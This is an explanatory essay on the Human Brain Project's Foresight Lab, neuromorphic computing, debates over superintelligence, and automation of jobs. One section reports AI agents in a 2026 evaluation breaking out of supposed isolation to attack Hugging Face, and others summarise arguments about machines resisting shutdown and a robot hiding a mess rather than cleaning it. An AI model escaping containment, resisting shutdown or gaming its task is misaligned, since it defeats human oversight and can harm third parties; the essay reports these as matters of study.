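# The Human Brain Project Foresight Lab on future computing, robotics and AI

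## What the Foresight Lab was and what it studied

In March 2016, the sociologist Nikolas Rose and his colleagues in the Foresight Lab at King's College London, Christine Aicardi and Michael Reinsborough, published the report *Future Computing and Robotics*. They argued that computing modelled on the brain would contribute to artificial intelligence (AI). They also argued that the social harms AI could do within a few years deserved attention before speculation about superintelligence, machines far more capable than any person.

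From 2013 to 2020, the Foresight Lab was a social science team within the Human Brain Project (HBP), the programme it studied. The HBP was the EU's ten-year flagship research programme in neuroscience, medicine and brain-inspired computing. *Looking Back on the Human Brain Project's Foresight Lab 2013-2020* (Aicardi, Datta Burton and colleagues, 2023) describes the Lab's mission as anticipating the social and ethical implications of the knowledge and technology the project might produce.

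### The Human Brain Project

The HBP began in October 2013. Its goal, according to Scientific American's *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer*, was to understand the human brain by modelling it in a computer. Henry Markram, the neuroscientist who initiated the project, had promised to simulate the human brain within ten years. Around half of the project's divisions did research or gathered data on the brain. The rest built six computing platforms, for organising neuroscience data, simulating brains, supercomputing, mining medical records, neuromorphic computing (computing on hardware modelled partly on the structure and signalling of nerve cells) and robotics. The plan was that computers would help neuroscientists handle their data, and that what they learned about the brain would help engineers build better computers.

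Many neuroscientists disliked the plan from the start. On 7 July 2014, nine months after the launch, a large group published the *Open message to the European Commission concerning the Human Brain Project* (2014). They objected to poor governance and a scientific approach they considered too narrow. The immediate trigger was a proposal for the next round of funding, from which the project's leaders had removed a neuroscience subproject and 18 laboratories with it. The signatories asked for a transparent review. If that failed, they wanted the Commission to move the money into grants for individual investigators, and they pledged to boycott the projects that were supposed to partner with the HBP. Over 700 scientists and students had signed by 24 July, when Science|Business' *Human Brain project retains the confidence of the EU* (2014) reported the Commission's answer. Officials defended the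 project's right to set its own scientific scope but agreed to examine its management.

The reforms went further than that answer suggested. The Commission's reviewers met in Brussels in January 2015, while a separate mediation process brought together people from inside and outside the project. According to Rose, Aicardi and Reinsborough (2015) in *Foresight report on Future Neuroscience*, both groups delivered their conclusions in early March and largely agreed. They told the HBP to bring back systems and cognitive neuroscience, turn six separate platforms into one infrastructure that outside scientists could use, and reform its management. The board of directors took over the powers of the three executive directors, including Markram, and the new structure separated scientific direction from management. The protesters thus won on scientific breadth and governance but did not get the funding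 reallocated.

The project ran until September 2023. According to the Human Brain Project's own closing figures in *Pioneering Digital Neuroscience*, it involved 155 institutions in 19 countries, produced more than 3,000 publications and cost €607 million, including partners' contributions. Headlines had called it a "billion-euro project", a much higher figure that is consistent with the open letter's estimate of about €50 million a year in coming funding from the Commission and another €50 million for partnering projects, mostly from national funders. The project left behind EBRAINS, a shared digital infrastructure for brain research, rather than a simulated human brain. According to EBRAINS's *Independent expert report*, outside experts praised the project's brain atlases, its simulation platforms and its advances in neuromorphic computing and robotics. EBRAINS is the project's successor,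 so its account is not neutral, but the list gives an idea of where the results were.

A small part of the HBP's budget paid for people to study the project's social and ethical side. The first 30 months, called the ramp-up phase, cover the period of the 2016 report. In that phase the core project cost €72.5 million, of which the Commission paid €54 million. The Ethics and Society programme received €3 million, or about 4 per cent. Over the next two years it received €4 million out of €89 million. EBRAINS puts the share at 3 to 5 per cent over the project's whole life. The Foresight Lab shared this money with philosophers, public engagement specialists and the staff who checked compliance with ethics rules. Even so, the arrangement was unusual. The Graphene Flagship, which the Commission launched alongside the HBP, had no comparable programme and handled ethics as part of its administration.

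### Responsible research and foresight

The programme's guiding idea was responsible research and innovation (RRI), an approach in which researchers, the public and other affected groups consider the consequences of research while it is under way and adjust it. RRI grew partly out of disappointment with an older model, used in the Human Genome Project, of funding scholars to study the ethical, legal and social implications of genetics. Critics concluded that the scholars' work had no discernible effect on the genetic research, which is the kind of influence RRI was intended to have.

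*Foresight Report On Future Medicine* (Rose, Aicardi and Reinsborough, 2015) uses a four-step version from a British research funder. *Anticipating* means describing the possible effects of research, intended or not, without trying to predict which will happen. *Reflecting* means questioning the purposes and assumptions behind the research and admitting what the researchers don't know. *Engaging* means opening those questions to people outside the laboratory. *Acting* means using the answers to change the course of the research. The steps overlap in practice. For example, a patient group might spot a problem in a plan for using hospital records that a researcher who never meets patients would miss. If the researcher hears about it early enough, the design can still change.

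It is difficult to address a technology's harms early enough because its makers can change it easily only while it is young, when nobody knows what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, other systems depend on the technology and it is hard to change. Scholars call this the Collingridge dilemma, after David Collingridge, who wrote about the social control of technology. Foresight is one way of trying to reduce the problem.

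The Lab's members distinguished foresight from forecasting. Forecasters look for the single most probable future, often by calculating from past trends, and treat uncertainty as missing knowledge. People doing foresight explore several plausible futures to inform present choices. They hold that some uncertainty can't be removed, because the future depends partly on decisions people have not yet made. For example, a forecaster might estimate how many care homes will use robots in ten years. A foresight team would ask what life in a care home would be like if robots replaced nurses or if they assisted them, and which design decisions today make each outcome more likely.

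The Lab produced three foresight reports in the ramp-up phase, one for each of the HBP's main research areas:

- *Future Medicine* (March 2015) dealt with the plan to search patient records from many European hospitals for biological "signatures" of brain disease, and with the privacy problems this raised.
- *Future Neuroscience* (December 2015) dealt with what it would take to get rival groups of brain modellers to share data and an infrastructure, a subject the team chose after the protest and the review.
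- *Future Computing and Robotics* (March 2016) dealt with intelligent machines and their effects on care, work, privacy, war and energy use.

### How the team made the third report

Rose, Aicardi and Reinsborough began by scanning the academic and popular literature for themes. They interviewed scientists, and could also draw on the ethics programme's earlier interviews with senior HBP researchers about ethical concerns. They then discussed the themes in webinars they ran with the Danish Board of Technology Foundation, which specialises in public debate about technology. Each webinar had an invited audience of 25 to 35 people, and the organisers recorded the discussion for later analysis.

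Two of these webinars contributed to the computing report. The first, on 7 January 2015, was about dual use, the possibility that research meant for civilian benefit will serve military or harmful purposes. Its sessions ranged from infectious disease research to autonomous weapons and the ethics of AI. The second, on 9 October 2015, brought external experts together with HBP researchers for four hours. Participants considered the organisers' questions, which the Danish Board of Technology's *Webinar* (2015) lists: what to expect from intelligent machines, what good robots would look like, whether people could agree on basic rules for designing robots, and whether robots might become smart enough to override those rules. They also discussed brain-computer interfaces and panpsychism, the doctrine that mind is present in all matter. At least some speakers were paired. The Board's *The future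 of robotics, brains and ICT* lists a talk by Peter Asaro of the New School in New York, "Are the robots coming for our brain?", with a commentary by Anna Lührs of the Jülich research centre in Germany.

For the earlier medicine report, the team had written short fictional scenarios, or vignettes, about how the HBP's work might turn out, and used them to start discussion at a seminar with researchers and outsiders. Rose and colleagues explain in the neuroscience report that fiction had suited the project's first year, when the direction of the research was still unsettled. After the review and the mediation, the HBP was negotiating a roadmap with the Commission, so the Lab started from that plan instead of inventing alternatives. The same reasoning applied to the computing report, which followed three months later. The decision to stop using fiction was about timing, since the Lab returned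 to science-fiction-like scenarios in its later workshops on military and security uses.

The medicine report gives a more general reason for the horizon of five to ten years. Rose and colleagues argued there that foresight for policy works best at close range, which they put at 5 to 15 years, because over longer periods it is hard to find evidence for how far, and in which direction, the future might vary. They were impatient with ethical debate about implausible or very distant situations. A shorter horizon also matched the decisions that the HBP's managers had to take, since the project had only ten years to run. The team gave priority to the short view during the ramp-up phase and meant to look up to 25 years ahead in later phases.

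Interviews and webinars are good ways to find concerns that an outsider would not think of and to learn how researchers see their responsibilities. They can also reveal disagreement among experts. They cannot give the probability of any outcome, and a few dozen invited people are not a representative sample of European citizens or AI researchers. The team worked for the HBP, as did many of the people it consulted. Someone with no stake in the project's success might have asked harder questions, although a complete outsider would probably not have had the same access.

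A set of plausible futures is much harder to score for accuracy than a forecast, which is fair enough when the purpose is to prepare people. But Rose and his colleagues also ranked risks, putting near-term social harms ahead of superintelligence, and that ranking depends on judgements about what is likely and when. By choosing to look no further than ten years ahead, they decided part of the ranking before any evidence came in. The longer-term question had already been raised, since the agenda for the October webinar included machines overriding their rules. The team's evidence supports the claim that the near-term harms were plausible, but it is much weaker support for the claim that the distant ones could wait.

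### Brain-inspired networks and machines

The technology behind the report comes in two families, and they are easy to confuse because people call both of them neural networks.

An *artificial neural network* is a machine-learning model built from highly simplified neurons. Each neuron takes in numbers x₁, x₂ and so on, multiplies each by a weight, adds the results together with a constant b, and passes the sum through a fixed function f:

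y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

The output y is another number, which passes to other neurons. Learning means adjusting the weights. Because a small change in a weight produces a small change in the output, a computer can calculate which way to adjust each weight to reduce the network's errors, and repeat this many millions of times. Nearly all the AI systems in wide use today, including chatbots, are networks of this kind and run on conventional digital chips.

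A *spiking neural network* is closer to biology. Its neurons communicate by discrete pulses in time, as biological neurons do. In a common textbook version, each neuron has a voltage V that incoming current I pushes up and that leaks back towards a resting value:

τ dV/dt = −(V − V_rest) + R·I

Here τ sets how slowly the voltage leaks away and R how strongly the current acts on it. When V reaches a threshold, the neuron emits a spike and resets. Because the voltage leaks, the timing of input pulses matters. Suppose each pulse raises the voltage by 6 millivolts, the threshold is 10 millivolts above rest, and τ is 10 milliseconds. Two pulses that arrive together raise the voltage by 12 millivolts, and the neuron fires. If they arrive 20 milliseconds apart, the first has decayed to 0.8 millivolts when the second arrives, so the total reaches only 6.8 millivolts and the neuron does not fire.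 An artificial neuron adds its two inputs and gives the same output in both cases, unless its designer supplies the timing as extra information.

Hardware for spiking networks can save energy because a neuron that is not firing does not need to send anything. However, a spike either occurs or does not, so the smooth calculation used to train artificial networks does not work, and researchers have had to find workarounds.

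Conventional computers simulate large spiking networks slowly and use a lot of energy doing so. The HBP therefore supported two machines designed for the purpose. SpiNNaker, at the University of Manchester, is fully digital. Steve Furber and his team built it from chips that each hold 18 small processors of the kind found in mobile phones. Software on each processor updates the voltages of up to about a thousand neurons. When a neuron fires, the chip sends a small message containing that neuron's address, and the network copies it to every processor simulating a neuron that receives input from the one that fired. SpiNNaker runs in biological real time, so a second of simulated activity takes a second. Furber's purpose was largely scientific. The University of Manchester's *The man who is building a brain* presents the machine as a way for researchers to model areas of the brain and test hypotheses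 about how it works.

The Heidelberg machine, BrainScaleS, is partly analogue. Its designers built small electronic circuits in which a real voltage rises, leaks and triggers a pulse according to roughly the same equation as above, so software doesn't have to calculate the neuron's voltage. Only the pulses between circuits are digital. The circuits sit on a silicon wafer about 20 centimetres across. Manufacturers would normally cut the wafer into separate chips, but leaving it whole allows very dense connections. The circuits run up to 10,000 times faster than biology, so a simulated day can go by in about nine seconds, which is useful for studying slow processes such as learning. BrainScaleS is less flexible than SpiNNaker, whose users can change the neuron model by rewriting software. BrainScaleS users have to work with the circuits on the wafer, no two of which behave exactly alike.

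The third technology was the neurorobotics platform, which let researchers connect a simulated brain to a simulated robot in a virtual room. The robot's camera and touch sensors sent signals to the brain model, the model's activity moved the robot, and the movement changed what the sensors picked up. Researchers could therefore test whether a brain model could control behaviour, which they couldn't do with a model in isolation. People disagreed about whether any of this amounted to AI research.

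Both neuromorphic machines grew out of projects that started in 2005, eight years before the HBP and its ethics programme existed. Their basic designs were fixed before the Foresight Lab could comment on them.

One of the hopes for such hardware was that it would use less energy, and figures from the 2016 report make it possible to work out how far it had to go. A SpiNNaker chip runs about 16,000 neurons on 1 watt. The human brain has about 86 billion neurons, so

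86,000,000,000 ÷ 16,000 ≈ 5.4 million chips,

which at 1 watt each need about 5.4 megawatts, enough for several thousand homes. The brain manages on about 20 watts. The gap is a factor of roughly 270,000.

This estimate is crude, and some of its errors make the total too low while others make it too high. It scales power in proportion to the number of chips and leaves out cooling, power supplies and the links between circuit boards. Manchester's full machine, completed in 2018, has 57,600 chips and needs up to about 100 kilowatts, or 1.7 watts per chip. At that rate the total would be over 9 megawatts. The figure of 16,000 neurons also applies only to simple neurons with around a thousand connections each. Many neurons in the cerebral cortex have several times as many, and a chip that has to handle more connections can run fewer neurons. But counting all neurons alike exaggerates the work,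 because about four fifths of the brain's neurons are in the cerebellum, and most of those are tiny cells with only a handful of inputs. The chip also used manufacturing technology that was already old in 2016, and newer designs do more per watt.

The largest simplification is to compare the machine and the brain as if they did the same work. The machine would use 5.4 megawatts to compute 86 billion simplified voltages, without the branching shapes, chemistry or growth of real cells, so it would do less than the brain does on 20 watts. The figure is also not an estimate of how much power an intelligent machine needs, since such a machine need not copy the brain neuron by neuron.

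## Whether the brain project was AI research, and which AI risks come first

Many HBP researchers said their work was not AI. If they were right, the social consequences of AI were largely other people's responsibility, so the Foresight Lab had to address this claim before it could say much about risk.

The researchers had a reasonable case for distinguishing their work from AI. People who simulate cortex want to know how it works, and they judge a model by whether its activity matches recordings from living tissue. Machine learning researchers want a system that does a task well, and will use a method no brain could use if it reduces errors. In a 2015 interview that Greguric published as *Richard Walker, Human Brain Project* (2017), the HBP's official spokesman described a draft reconstruction of about 30,000 neurons from the rat neocortex. Its makers wanted a faithful copy of brain tissue.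 Researchers in the two fields may also have less to learn from each other than the shared word "neural" suggests. According to GESDA's *neuromorphic computing*, an overview by a Geneva foundation that tracks emerging science, the details of how brain cells signal leave limited room for borrowing from AI.

Rose and his colleagues disagreed with the researchers about where the boundary between neuroscience and AI lay. SpiNNaker could run artificial neural networks as well as spiking ones. Spiking networks belonged to both fields, since neuroscientists used them to model the brain and engineers studied them as a way to make AI efficient. Several HBP subprojects could also contribute to specialised AI, meaning AI built for particular tasks, regardless of their researchers' intentions.

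To some extent the two sides were answering different questions. The researchers described what their work was for, and the Lab described what others could do with it. Because the Lab's job was to anticipate consequences, possible uses matter more here than intentions. Walker's own account also makes it hard to separate the project from AI. He said the project ultimately wanted to emulate the brain's computational abilities, and to put brain circuits on chips as a new class of computer. He gave recognising a cat in a picture as an example of something a five-year-old could do and no computer could. That is an AI task by any definition, and by 2015 artificial neural networks on conventional chips could already do it.

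Still, "could contribute" is a weak claim, because almost any research in computing could contribute to AI.

### What neuromorphic computing has contributed

The best evidence is SpiNNaker's successor, which Scholze, Partzsch and colleagues (2026) describe in *The SpiNNaker2 chip*. Furber is a co-author, and HBP grants paid for part of the work. Each chip has 152 processors, up from 18 in the original, and can simulate about 150,000 simple neurons, up from 16,000. The designers also gave every processor a circuit for multiplying matrices, the main operation in artificial neural networks. They present the chip as a bridge between neuromorphic computing and mainstream AI, so the Lab was right on this point.

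How well the chip performs depends heavily on the job. Scholze and colleagues compare it with the Nvidia A100, a graphics processor (GPU) that many data centres use for AI:

| Job | Energy, SpiNNaker2 | Energy, A100 | Time on SpiNNaker2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event-based language model | 65 millijoules | 1,190 millijoules | 8 times as long |
| Image-processing layer | 2.2 millijoules | 7.0 millijoules | 57 times as long |
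| Large matrix multiplication | 17.1 millijoules | 4.2 millijoules | 720 times as long |

The language model did well because its designers built it for this kind of hardware. Like spiking neurons, its neurons stay silent until their value crosses a threshold. The test also handled one input at a time, which put the GPU at a disadvantage because GPUs save energy by processing many inputs together. On the large matrix multiplication, SpiNNaker2 was slower and used more energy, mostly because it had to keep fetching data from external memory. Such multiplications make up most of the computation in training a large language model.

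Intel's neuromorphic chip Loihi 2 has had comparable successes. According to *Spike-driven Large Language Model* (2026), researchers ran language models on it with as little as a tenth of the energy used by edge GPUs, the small processors that go into devices such as cameras and robots. They first simplified the models heavily, so that each weight takes one of only three values (about 1.58 bits).

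None of the leading AI models depends on neuromorphic chips. No such chip can run a language model as large as those the leading companies deploy, according to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), and the largest spiking language models are 100 to 1,000 times smaller. If anything, neuromorphic computing depends on conventional hardware. Most neuromorphic processors run networks trained on GPUs or other conventional hardware, as *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains, and *Neuromorphic Computing* (2025) reports that in many applications researchers run even spiking networks on GPUs. According to *More than MACs* (2025), modern AI took off when researchers paired neural networks with GPUs, which happened to suit them.

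Neuromorphic chips look more promising in small devices and robots, where power is scarce. Alois Knoll of the Technical University of Munich made this case at a robotics conference covered by Wei (2026) in *WRC2026*, asking whether the world could supply enough electricity for a billion or more humanoid robots that computed the way today's AI does. On this account, brain-like computing is entering robots through perception and low-level control. The chips have also attracted some commercial interest. Peddie (2026), in *Sparxity brings sparse computing to Jülich*, reports that the company selling SpiNNaker2 machines has installed one with 656,640 processors on 4,320 chips at the Jülich Supercomputing Centre, and is expanding into running trained AI models. *Hardware Acceleration for Neural Networks* (2025) and the UK government's *Future Computing* both predict that such chips will work alongside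 conventional processors rather than replace them.

The HBP contributed only a little to specialised AI, and the leading models of 2026 would very probably be much the same without it. This matters for the argument about risk because it means that progress in simulating brains was a poor guide to how close human-level AI was.

### Dancing with pixies

Another doubt about the HBP was whether a simulated brain could ever have a mind. Mark Bishop, a computer scientist at Goldsmiths, University of London, spoke about this at the Lab's webinar in October 2015, and Steve Furber gave the commentary. Furber's Manchester colleague David Lester was also at the webinar, but the Danish Board of Technology lists him as the commentator on a talk about brain-computer interfaces.

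Bishop (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence is stupid and causal reasoning wont fix it*, argues against the claim that running the right program is enough to produce conscious experience. His argument, which he calls "dancing with pixies", is a reductio, which assumes the claim and derives something absurd from it. He begins with an imaginary machine of Alan Turing's. Its one arm moves between three positions, Q1, Q2 and Q3, one step per clock tick, unless a brake holds it still. The machine's next state therefore depends on its present state and its input. Because its memory is finite, a digital computer is a machine of the same type, with vastly more states.

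Imagine someone runs a supposedly conscious robot for ten minutes and records everything its sensors receive. Once the input is known, the program's many possible paths reduce to one list of states. For Turing's machine, with the brake on for the first tick and off afterwards, the list begins Q1, Q1, Q2, Q3, Q1, Q2.

An ordinary digital counter can reproduce this list. Bishop reads the counter's 0 and 1 as Q1, 2 as Q2, 3 as Q3, 4 as Q1 and 5 as Q2. As the counter advances, it goes through the machine's states in the right order. The robot would need only a longer counter and a longer key.

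An ordinary object such as a rock could replace the counter. Bishop borrows from the philosopher Hilary Putnam the principle that an object exposed to outside influences is in a different total physical state at each moment, so the rock's successive states can stand in for the counter's numbers. If going through the robot's list of states is enough for experience, the rock has the robot's experience, and so does every other ordinary object. Bishop finds this extreme form of panpsychism incredible and concludes that running a program is not enough for consciousness. In a note he extends this conclusion to Markram's brain simulations and the HBP.

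The philosopher David Chalmers objected that the counter does not run the program. If the brake had been on at the third tick, Turing's machine would have stayed where it was, but the counter would still have moved on. To run a program, a system must also be able to respond correctly to other inputs. Bishop answered by imagining a robot from which an engineer deletes, one at a time, the program branches that the recorded input never uses. No deletion changes anything that happens during the run, and at the end only the bare list is left. If the robot's experience disappears during this process, Bishop argued, then its experience depended on events that never occurred. A defender of Chalmers can reply that the unused branches are part of the robot's physical structure even while they are idle. That reply seems adequate to block the inference from a conscious robot to a conscious rock, though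 it does not show that any program is conscious.

Unlike Bishop, Furber and Lester thought a mind could in principle run on something other than biological tissue. Rose and his colleagues linked this view to SpiNNaker's design. The machine keeps the equations for a neuron's voltage and the pattern of spikes between neurons, and discards the rest of the cell. This leaves out nothing essential if what matters about a neuron is the signals it sends and when. Researchers need not hold this view to use SpiNNaker, since they can test theories of the brain on it while doubting that it will ever feel anything. Furber later sounded less sure. In the University of Manchester's *Will Manchester supercomputer reveal insights into mysteries of the brain?* (2022), he said researchers did not know whether modelling on classical scientific principles would ever properly recreate human consciousness.

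The dispute is still open. In 2026 the journal *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* completed a collection with 50 commentaries responding to the neuroscientist Anil Seth on conscious AI and biological naturalism, the view that consciousness depends on properties of living things.

Whether a machine feels anything has limited bearing on AI risk, because a program that breaks into a hospital's computers does the same damage either way. But Bishop also made a prediction about ability. In 2020 he wrote that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across most kinds of task, was as far away as ever, and that machines without understanding would fail to carry knowledge from one domain to another. That prediction has held up badly. General-purpose models now write software, answer medical questions and prove theorems, and they may well do all of it without feeling anything.

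### Whether superintelligence was a distraction

The "singularity" is a hypothetical point at which machines design better machines so quickly that they leave human abilities far behind. Rose and his colleagues called talk of a coming singularity premature and a distraction from existing problems. The AI of 2016 was specialised, but it could already do harm through its effects on jobs, privacy and war. They also objected that private companies and philanthropists led the debate, because decisions about which dangers matter concern everyone.

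In support, they cited people who built AI. Mustafa Suleyman, a founder of the AI company DeepMind, had said in 2015 that existential risk had become a distraction from the real questions of ethics and safety. His co-founder Demis Hassabis had said that the technology to worry about was decades away, though he thought it was good to start the conversation. Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese company Baidu, had compared fear of killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

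Even then, this appeal was weaker than it looked. DeepMind's third founder, Shane Legg, had said in a 2011 interview that AI was his number one risk for the century, and had given a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2028. All three founders signed an open letter in January 2015 calling for research on keeping AI robust and beneficial. The worry also extended beyond companies and donors. According to Greguric, the HBP's spokesman warned that emerging technology raised serious questions about losing control over the goals of machines. Chris Eliasmith, a brain modeller at the University of Waterloo in Canada, proposed a fifty-year timeline for artificial minds and urged researchers, governments and companies to discuss the drawbacks as well as the benefits.

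The University of Manchester's profile of Furber gives his estimate that simulating a brain would take tens of megawatts, and uses it to reassure readers that robots will not outsmart them soon. Companies have since built AI data centres that draw far more power, to run models that do not copy the brain.

### The case for starting early

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that an extremely capable machine could pursue almost any objective, good or bad. Acquiring resources and avoiding being switched off would help with most objectives, so a badly chosen one could bring the machine into conflict with people. If the machine were much more capable than they were, they might not get a chance to correct the mistake. People therefore have to solve the problem before building the machine, and nobody knows how long that will take.

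This argument does not require superintelligence to be close. In 2014 the computer scientist Stuart Russell, writing with Stephen Hawking and two other physicists, argued that if an advanced alien civilisation told us it would arrive in a few decades, nobody would propose waiting until it landed. Experts did not rule out a shorter wait, either. In 2012 and 2013, Bostrom and Vincent Müller surveyed AI researchers about when machines could do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. Among the most-cited researchers, the median estimates were 2024 for a 10 per cent chance and 2050 for a 50 per cent chance. Only 29 people in that group replied, and they were guessing, but 2024 was within the Foresight Lab's own horizon of five to ten years.

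The best argument against early work is that it may be useless. In 2016 nobody knew what advanced AI would look like, and much of the theory from that time fits today's language models poorly. But some early work proved useful. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, several of whom worried about long-term risk, published a method for training a system on people's judgements of its behaviour. Companies later used versions of this method to turn raw language models into usable chatbots.

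That example also suggests that the two concerns need not compete. In June 2016, three months after the Lab's report, Dario Amodei and colleagues published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which discussed a cleaning robot that might knock over a vase to finish faster, or hide a mess instead of cleaning it. People who want safe household robots and people worried about superintelligence both have to solve such problems. By 2018, the Lab's members and their collaborators were treating existential risk and nearer hazards together in *Accompanying technology development in the Human Brain Project*.

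Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the distraction claim in experiments, published in 2025, with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Reading about existential risk made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which remained their greater concern. This is good evidence about public attitudes, but it does not settle the effect on research budgets or lawmakers' time, where more for one subject can mean less for another.

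### What has happened to the forecast

In May 2023 Hassabis and Legg signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. That year Suleyman, who had left DeepMind, published *The Coming Wave*, a book about how hard it would be to contain AI and synthetic biology. Ng did not change his mind, and said he could not see how AI would cause extinction. Anyone who took the founders' opinions as evidence in 2016 should give some weight to their later ones, although people who sell AI may gain from making it sound powerful.

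In November 2026 the independent evaluator METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. This is a modest version of the feedback that people assume when they talk about a singularity. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR found that about 700 supposedly isolated agents had joined the attack. Nobody died, and the episode was far from a takeover, but it meant that investigators could now study loss of control over AI systems in logs.

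Public bodies have also entered the debate. In 2023 the UK founded an institute to test advanced models, now called the AI Security Institute. In December 2026 it reported that such models were becoming harder to oversee. Since August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to evaluate general-purpose models itself. Germany's research ministry funded *Uncontrollable artificial intelligence*, a project on whether AI could escape control, which ITAS ran at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology from 2024 to 2025. The project's publications examine the unspoken assumptions behind such fears. But the Lab's complaint about private control still partly holds. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster.

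Rose and his colleagues were right if by "premature" they meant that no superintelligence would appear within ten years. But if they meant that serious preparation could safely wait for decades, the events of 2026 are strong evidence against that view.

Their claim about priorities is a separate matter, because the date AGI arrives does not settle it. Even if AGI arrives next year, it could still be true that a team of social scientists in Europe would have done more good in 2016 by working on surveillance or care robots than on superintelligence, because they understood those subjects and could influence the people responsible. Early work on controlling AGI could still be the better choice even if AGI is fifty years away, provided the stakes are high enough and few others are doing it. Ranking the risks means comparing how bad each harm would be, how likely it is, how far extra work would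 reduce it and how many people are already working on it.

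## Machines that replace people or assist them: jobs, care and emotion

Rose and his colleagues ranked the near-term harms of AI ahead of existential risk, but they did not think those harms were inevitable. Much depended on whether designers tried to remove people from a system or to build machines that extend what the people in it can do.

The Lab drew this distinction from two writers. The computer scientist Terry Winograd wrote SHRDLU, a program of about 1970 that followed typed instructions about toy blocks. He later lost faith in that kind of AI and began studying how people use computers. In a 2006 essay he contrasted engineers who model human thought to reproduce it with designers who start from what people are doing and look for ways to help. David Mindell, a historian of engineering at MIT, came to a similar view by studying machines already in use. In *Our Robots, Ourselves* (2015)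 he described undersea vehicles, spacecraft and drones that people called autonomous but that relied on human judgement throughout. In Robohub's *On the future of human-centered robotics* (2017) he argued that the new frontier was designing the relationships between people, robots and infrastructure.

### The self-driving car

The Lab used the self-driving car as its example. Engineers can aim for a car that needs no driver, and perhaps has no steering wheel, or they can use the same sensors and software to help a person drive better. Rose and his colleagues, following Mindell, preferred the second aim.

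People are bad at supervising a machine that rarely fails. When Google lent early self-driving cars to its employees, one employee turned round to look for a phone charger in the back seat while the car was going 65 miles an hour. Google stopped trying to share the driving between person and car, and set out to build a car that needed no driver. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Arizona while the employee who was meant to be watching the road was streaming a television show. Assistance works better when the driver keeps driving. According to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body, automatic emergency braking roughly halves the number of cars that run into the one in front. In 2024 the institute found no convincing evidence that systems which take over the steering and speed prevent crashes.

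In 2025 researchers at Waymo, Google's sister company, reported that over 56.7 million miles its driverless cars had 85 per cent fewer crashes causing serious injury than human drivers in the same areas. Waymo was assessing its own cars, but the difference is large. Mindell was right that people would remain in the system, since Waymo's staff advise cars remotely when the software cannot interpret a situation. But on safety, the evidence now favours removing the driver, at least in the cities where Waymo operates, though this does not help taxi drivers who lose their work.

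### What brain-inspired engineers left out

Rose and his colleagues also objected that the HBP's own designers copied the way the brain processes information, hoping to match its low energy use, but ignored its social and emotional capacities. Human intelligence develops among other people, and emotion seems to be part of it. The neurologist Antonio Damasio described patients with damage to the front of the brain who still did well on intelligence tests but felt little emotion and made disastrous decisions about money and work.

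This was a fair criticism of the HBP's priorities, but it has proved less accurate as a guide to what machines would be able to do, because language models picked up a great deal of social skill from text without copying any part of the brain. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen asked people to chat with a person and a program at the same time and say which was human. When the researchers told the model GPT-4.5 to play a character, participants chose it over the real person 73 per cent of the time.

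### How many jobs machines could do

The Lab expected automation to reach routine professional work as well as factories and offices. One example was junior lawyers, who spend much of the day searching documents for relevant material, which software can do faster. A profession can be hard to automate as a whole even when most of its newest members' work is easy to automate.

Rose and his colleagues set out a disagreement about whether better design could prevent the losses. Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee, then both at MIT, wanted engineers and managers to design for complementarity, so that a worker with a machine produces more than either could alone. Martin Ford, a software entrepreneur who wrote *Rise of the Robots* (2015), doubted that markets would reward this. An employer who can replace a worker saves the whole wage, while the worker and the state bear most of the cost of unemployment.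 Brynjolfsson later moved some way towards Ford's view, arguing in his 2022 essay "The Turing Trap" that businesses had excessive incentives to automate, partly because the United States taxes labour more heavily than capital.

The Lab also cited the best-known number in this debate, that 47 per cent of American employment was at risk, but wrongly attributed it to "Oxford Business School". The journal version, Frey and Osborne's *The future of employment* (2016), lists their affiliations as the Oxford Martin School and Oxford University's Department of Engineering Science.

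Carl Benedikt Frey, an economist, and Michael Osborne, a machine learning researcher, first published the estimate in the working paper *The Future of Employment* (2013). At a workshop, machine learning researchers helped them label the 70 occupations they felt surest about as fully automatable (1) or not (0). Frey and Osborne then took nine measurements of each occupation from O\*NET, a US government database. These covered three things they expected would be hard to automate: handling objects in awkward spaces, creativity, and social skills such as negotiation.

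A statistical model learned how the nine measurements related to the labels. It gave each occupation a score f and converted the score into a probability:

P(automatable) = 1 / (1 + e^(−f))

A score of 0 therefore means a probability of 50 per cent, and a score of 0.85 means about 70 per cent. Frey and Osborne applied the model to 702 occupations and classed all workers in occupations at 70 per cent or above as high risk. These workers made up 47 per cent of employment, with 19 per cent at medium risk and 33 per cent at low risk.

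To check the model, they trained it on half of the labelled occupations and tested it on the other half, repeating this a hundred times. Given one occupation labelled automatable and one labelled not, the model ranked them correctly about 89 per cent of the time. This measured how well the model reproduced the experts' opinions, but it couldn't show that the experts were right, because nobody had yet automated most of those jobs.

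Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn published their reply, *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries* (2016), two months after the Foresight Lab's report. They objected that machines take over tasks, not whole occupations, and that people with the same job title do different things. Using a survey of what individual workers did, they estimated that 9 per cent of jobs were automatable, both in the United States and on average across 21 countries. The figure was 6 per cent in South Korea and 12 per cent in Austria. Many workers in occupations thought likely to be automated spent part of their time dealing with people face to face. Even the 9 per cent was not a forecast of job losses, since firms adopt technology slowly, workers switch tasks, and new technology creates some jobs.

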